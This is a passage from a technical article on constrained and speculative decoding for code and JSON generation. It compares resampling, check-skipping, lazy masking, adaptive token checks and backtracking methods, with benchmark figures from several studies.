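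Resampling can fail even if the score correctly identifies risky programs. Suppose that half of the flagged programs are right, compared with 80% of the others, but a new sample for a flagged problem is right only 40% of the time. Replacing 100 flagged programs then leaves about 40 correct programs instead of 50. Hard problems lower the success rate of both the original and the retry. DeepSeek-Coder may have gained on BigCodeBench because only 18% of its original programs were right, so resampling had few correct programs to replace.

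Test-based correction appears to use the same tests that determine the final result, so the gain mostly measures how often one of several further attempts succeeds. Many programmers have no such tests when they ask for code. For format violations, however, a system can use the validator to check whether a retry worked.

The poor results for AdaDec's method are inconclusive. For the same DeepSeek model, *AdaDec* reports a gain of five problems out of 164 on HumanEval+, while Rakasi and colleagues found a loss of two out of 31 on HumanEval. Rakasi and colleagues suspect that thresholds learned on one dataset work poorly on another. But *AdaDec* tested this on one model and found that the best threshold differed by less than 0.07 nats between kinds of coding task.

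### Skipping a larger model's check

A system can also use the score to skip unnecessary checks and save computation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them all in a single pass. Luo, Sandler and Fioretto (2026), in *From Positionwise Confidence to Prefix Scheduling*, tested whether a system can sometimes keep the start of a draft without this check. DiffuCoder 7B drafted HumanEval programs 32 tokens at a time, and Qwen3-32B was the checker. The system kept the longest opening run of tokens with high enough scores if that run had at least six tokens. After 64 unchecked tokens, it had to run a check.

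The simplest score, raw confidence, was the drafter's probability for each token it chose. The alternative was a small neural network that took as input the drafter's hidden state and 19 other numbers, including top-token probability and entropy. One version predicted the probability that the checker would accept every token up to a given position. Another predicted the probability that it would accept a token given that it had accepted all the earlier ones, which is 1 minus the hazard.

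Raw confidence did best in use, even though the version that predicts whole runs had a higher AUROC at most positions. At the settings below, each method solved 90.9% of the problems:

| Score | Checks saved per token | Tokens per second | Unchecked runs the checker would have accepted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always check) | – | 55.1 | – |
| Raw confidence | 13.4% | 58.1 | 98.1% |
| Learned, one token at a time | 12.5% | 56.3 | 97.1% |
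| Learned, whole run | 9.6% | 56.0 | 97.8% |

Better predictions at individual positions don't guarantee longer skips, because the system needs several high scores in a row. Luo and colleagues showed this by shuffling the scores at each position among drafts. The AUROC at every position stayed the same, but the average run that the system would accept based on raw confidence fell from 8.8 tokens to 1.6.

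Saving more checks didn't always save time either. If a normal round produces A tokens on average, a draft costs d and a check costs v, skipping a check is faster only if the system keeps more than

A × d / (d + v)

tokens. With A = 12 and a check that costs three times as much as a draft, the run must be longer than three tokens. When the system could skip checks for runs of any length, it made 21% fewer checks but slowed to 52.8 tokens per second, because it had to draft more often. With a minimum of 24 tokens, it reached 60.3.

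Some score is clearly better than none. Skipping checks at fixed intervals lowered the share of problems solved to between 59% and 73%.

All three scores are proxies for agreement with a larger model, which is different from correctness or validity. On MBPP+, with Qwen2.5-72B as the checker, only 75% of the tokens kept by raw confidence would have passed the check, compared with 93% and 95% for the learned scores. Yet decoding with raw confidence solved 76.5% of the problems, while decoding with the learned scores solved 74.3% and 75.1%, all within the margin of error of always checking. A checker can also accept a token that breaks a JSON Schema, so these results provide little evidence about how well the scores predict violations.

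### Checking only the chosen token

A decoder needs no risk estimate to prevent violations when a program can check tokens exactly and quickly. A mask changes greedy output only where the top token is disallowed, so the decoder can check just the token it is about to write and compute a full mask only if the checker rejects it. Zhang calls this lazy masking. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) used the same idea under the name "opportunistic masking". Only 4.4% of the greedy outputs from Zhang's best parser contained a rejected token, so the rest would never need a mask.

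The method also works for sampling. The decoder draws a token without a mask and, if the checker rejects it, draws again with one. An allowed token v then has the probability

p(v) + m × p(v)/Z = p(v)/Z

which is exactly its probability under an ordinary mask. In the `age` example, the decoder would need the mask 30% of the time.

Even a slow checker may need to run only a few times. A program can check the finished output and, if it is invalid, find the first disallowed token by binary search, which takes about nine more checks for 400 tokens. It can then restart decoding at that token with a mask, discarding only the text from that point on. Zhang proves that, under greedy decoding, this gives the same output as masking from the beginning.

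These guarantees assume that the checker accepts every valid token, including tokens that span several units of the grammar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on grade-school math problems in JSON. Its accuracy was 41.5% without a mask, 30.8% with a mask that rejected many tokens that span several units, and 41.8% with a mask that accepted them.

Full masks now slow JSON generation only modestly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured slowdowns of 1.05 to 1.27 times in vLLM, a program for serving language models, using one schema and two 8-billion-parameter models. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes a system that computes masks while the model runs, which can hide nearly all of the added time.

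If a single retry fixes each failure, a mask that adds 5% to the running time saves computation when more than about 5% of outputs fail, and one that adds 27% does so above about 27%. Many recent models fail less often than that on ordinary schemas, so validating at the end and retrying can take less computing time than a full mask. Lazy masking can take less time than either, because it checks one token per step and rarely computes a mask.

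An exact check can also prevent truncation without forecasting it. At every step, Zhang's decoder stores a valid ending that fits within the length limit. It departs from that ending only when it finds a more probable token that also leads to a valid ending within the limit. With a limit of 68 tokens, ordinary masking produced invalid outputs 6.5% of the time, and this decoder produced none. The average agreement with the correct graphs rose from 86.3 to 91.3 out of 100.

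### Checking a few tokens instead of the whole vocabulary

Some rules have masks that are slow to compute, but a program can still check one token at a time. The adaptive method by Lipkin and colleagues draws and checks tokens until one is allowed, removing each rejected token before drawing again. Because it removes only disallowed tokens, the allowed ones keep their relative probabilities, and the method picks each with exactly the probability it would have under the full mask.

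To estimate the feasible mass Z as well, the method continues until it has drawn another allowed token, which it uses only for counting:

estimate of Z = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Here ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first allowed one, and n is the number rejected in both rounds. Suppose the decoder in the `age` example rejects the quotation mark, accepts " 3" and then draws " 4". The estimate is 0.75 / 2 = 0.375. A single estimate can be far from the true 0.70, but averaging over all possible draws gives exactly 0.70.

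On a task where outputs had to match complicated text patterns, the method usually checked two or three tokens per step. It took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking the whole vocabulary, and accuracy was about the same. The time difference would be much smaller for a JSON grammar with a fast mask.

Lipkin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among outputs. They generated five in parallel, gave less weight to those with low-Z steps, and periodically replaced low-weight outputs with copies of higher-weight ones. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B models and measure validity for JSON and text patterns, and correct answers for SQL and planning goals.

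| Task | No check | Check drawn tokens | Five outputs weighted by Z | Ten full outputs, invalid ones dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON Schema | 68% | 78% | 90% | 85% |
| SQL | 53% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| Planning goals | 3% | 18% | 53% | 21% |
| Text patterns | 57% | 99% | 99% | 78% |

Weighting helped where the token check missed some violations, as with JSON, and made no difference for text patterns, where the check was exact. The weighted method estimates Z, which is 1 − m, so this is some of the best evidence that acting on invalid-token mass improves outputs. But much of the gain may come from running several outputs at once. Another method, which didn't estimate Z, ran ten outputs in parallel and dropped each one as soon as the checker rejected it. It reached 87% on JSON and 48% on planning goals. The weighted method also took 10.5 seconds per JSON output, compared with 3.8 seconds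 for checking drawn tokens alone.

### Going back after a dead end

A high m can also show that an earlier, allowed token was a mistake. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that needs a function for the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. The model gives 57% to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists, and 19% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. A mask permits "matrix" because other functions begin that way. After `matrix_`, m is 0.996, and the mask forces the model to finish a name to which it gave little probability. The most common result is `matrix_power`, which has a probability of 58% with the mask and 0.2% without it.

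AdapTrack can instead backtrack and replace earlier tokens. Like the ASAp algorithm, it lowers its estimate of how likely a prefix is to lead to valid output as the checker rejects continuations. If the corrected probability of an earlier token drops from a to b, the decoder keeps the token with probability b/a and otherwise draws a different one. In the example, the probability of "matrix" drops from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the decoder keeps it less than 1% of the time.

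For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B with greedy decoding, the results were:

| Test | No mask | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions, artificial examples | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| Renamed functions, code from GitHub | 18.9% | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| HumanEval in TypeScript | 44.7% | 47.2% | 49.7% |
| MBPP in TypeScript | 36.4% | 60.0% | 63.9% |

The first two tests consist of cases where a familiar name has changed, so they favor the method. On the general programming problems, its solve rate was 0.6 to 5.0 points higher than a mask's across four models. With two of those models, it solved fewer MBPP problems than decoding without a mask, which the study attributes to limitations of the type checker.

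On the artificial examples, AdapTrack ran the language model 20% to 60% more often than masking did. Going back at most two to eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

### Where a prediction still pays

If an operator controls the decoder and a program can check the rule token by token, the operator can prevent violations without a forecast. The decoder can still use invalid-token mass to choose between partial outputs or decide when to backtrack, but it then uses the mass as a measurement of the current step and doesn't need a calibrated probability of later failure.

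Prediction could be a little more useful when checking each token is slow. In AdapTrack's TypeScript tests, the type checker was too slow to run on the whole vocabulary, so the decoder checked tokens in descending order of probability and ignored the unlikely ones. An entropy threshold could reduce the number of checks further, but to be worth using, it would have to work better than checking only the chosen token or only the finished output.

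If an interface returns token probabilities but offers no suitable mask, a validator can still catch every violation once the output is finished, so a forecast saves only the tokens the model would have written after the alarm. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 3.5% of attempts in Verma's pipeline, a perfect alarm at the first token would save about 3% of the tokens. For a model that fails 28% of the time, it would save at most about 22%, and removing code fences or loosening a length limit may save more. If the interface returns no probabilities, the service can only validate and retry.

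Scores are most useful when the check takes a lot of time, as with a long test suite or a human review. The cost rule then applies directly, and the score is used to choose which outputs to check, much as Ye and colleagues used scores to choose which function calls to withhold. Most failures in such cases are valid outputs with wrong content. If a failure costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold for review is a 2% risk of failure, so the forecasts have to be accurate around 2%. *AdaDec* set its thresholds to classify the most tokens correctly, and Rakasi and colleagues set theirs to balance missed failures against needless corrections. Neither study tested whether its score was calibrated at risks that low.
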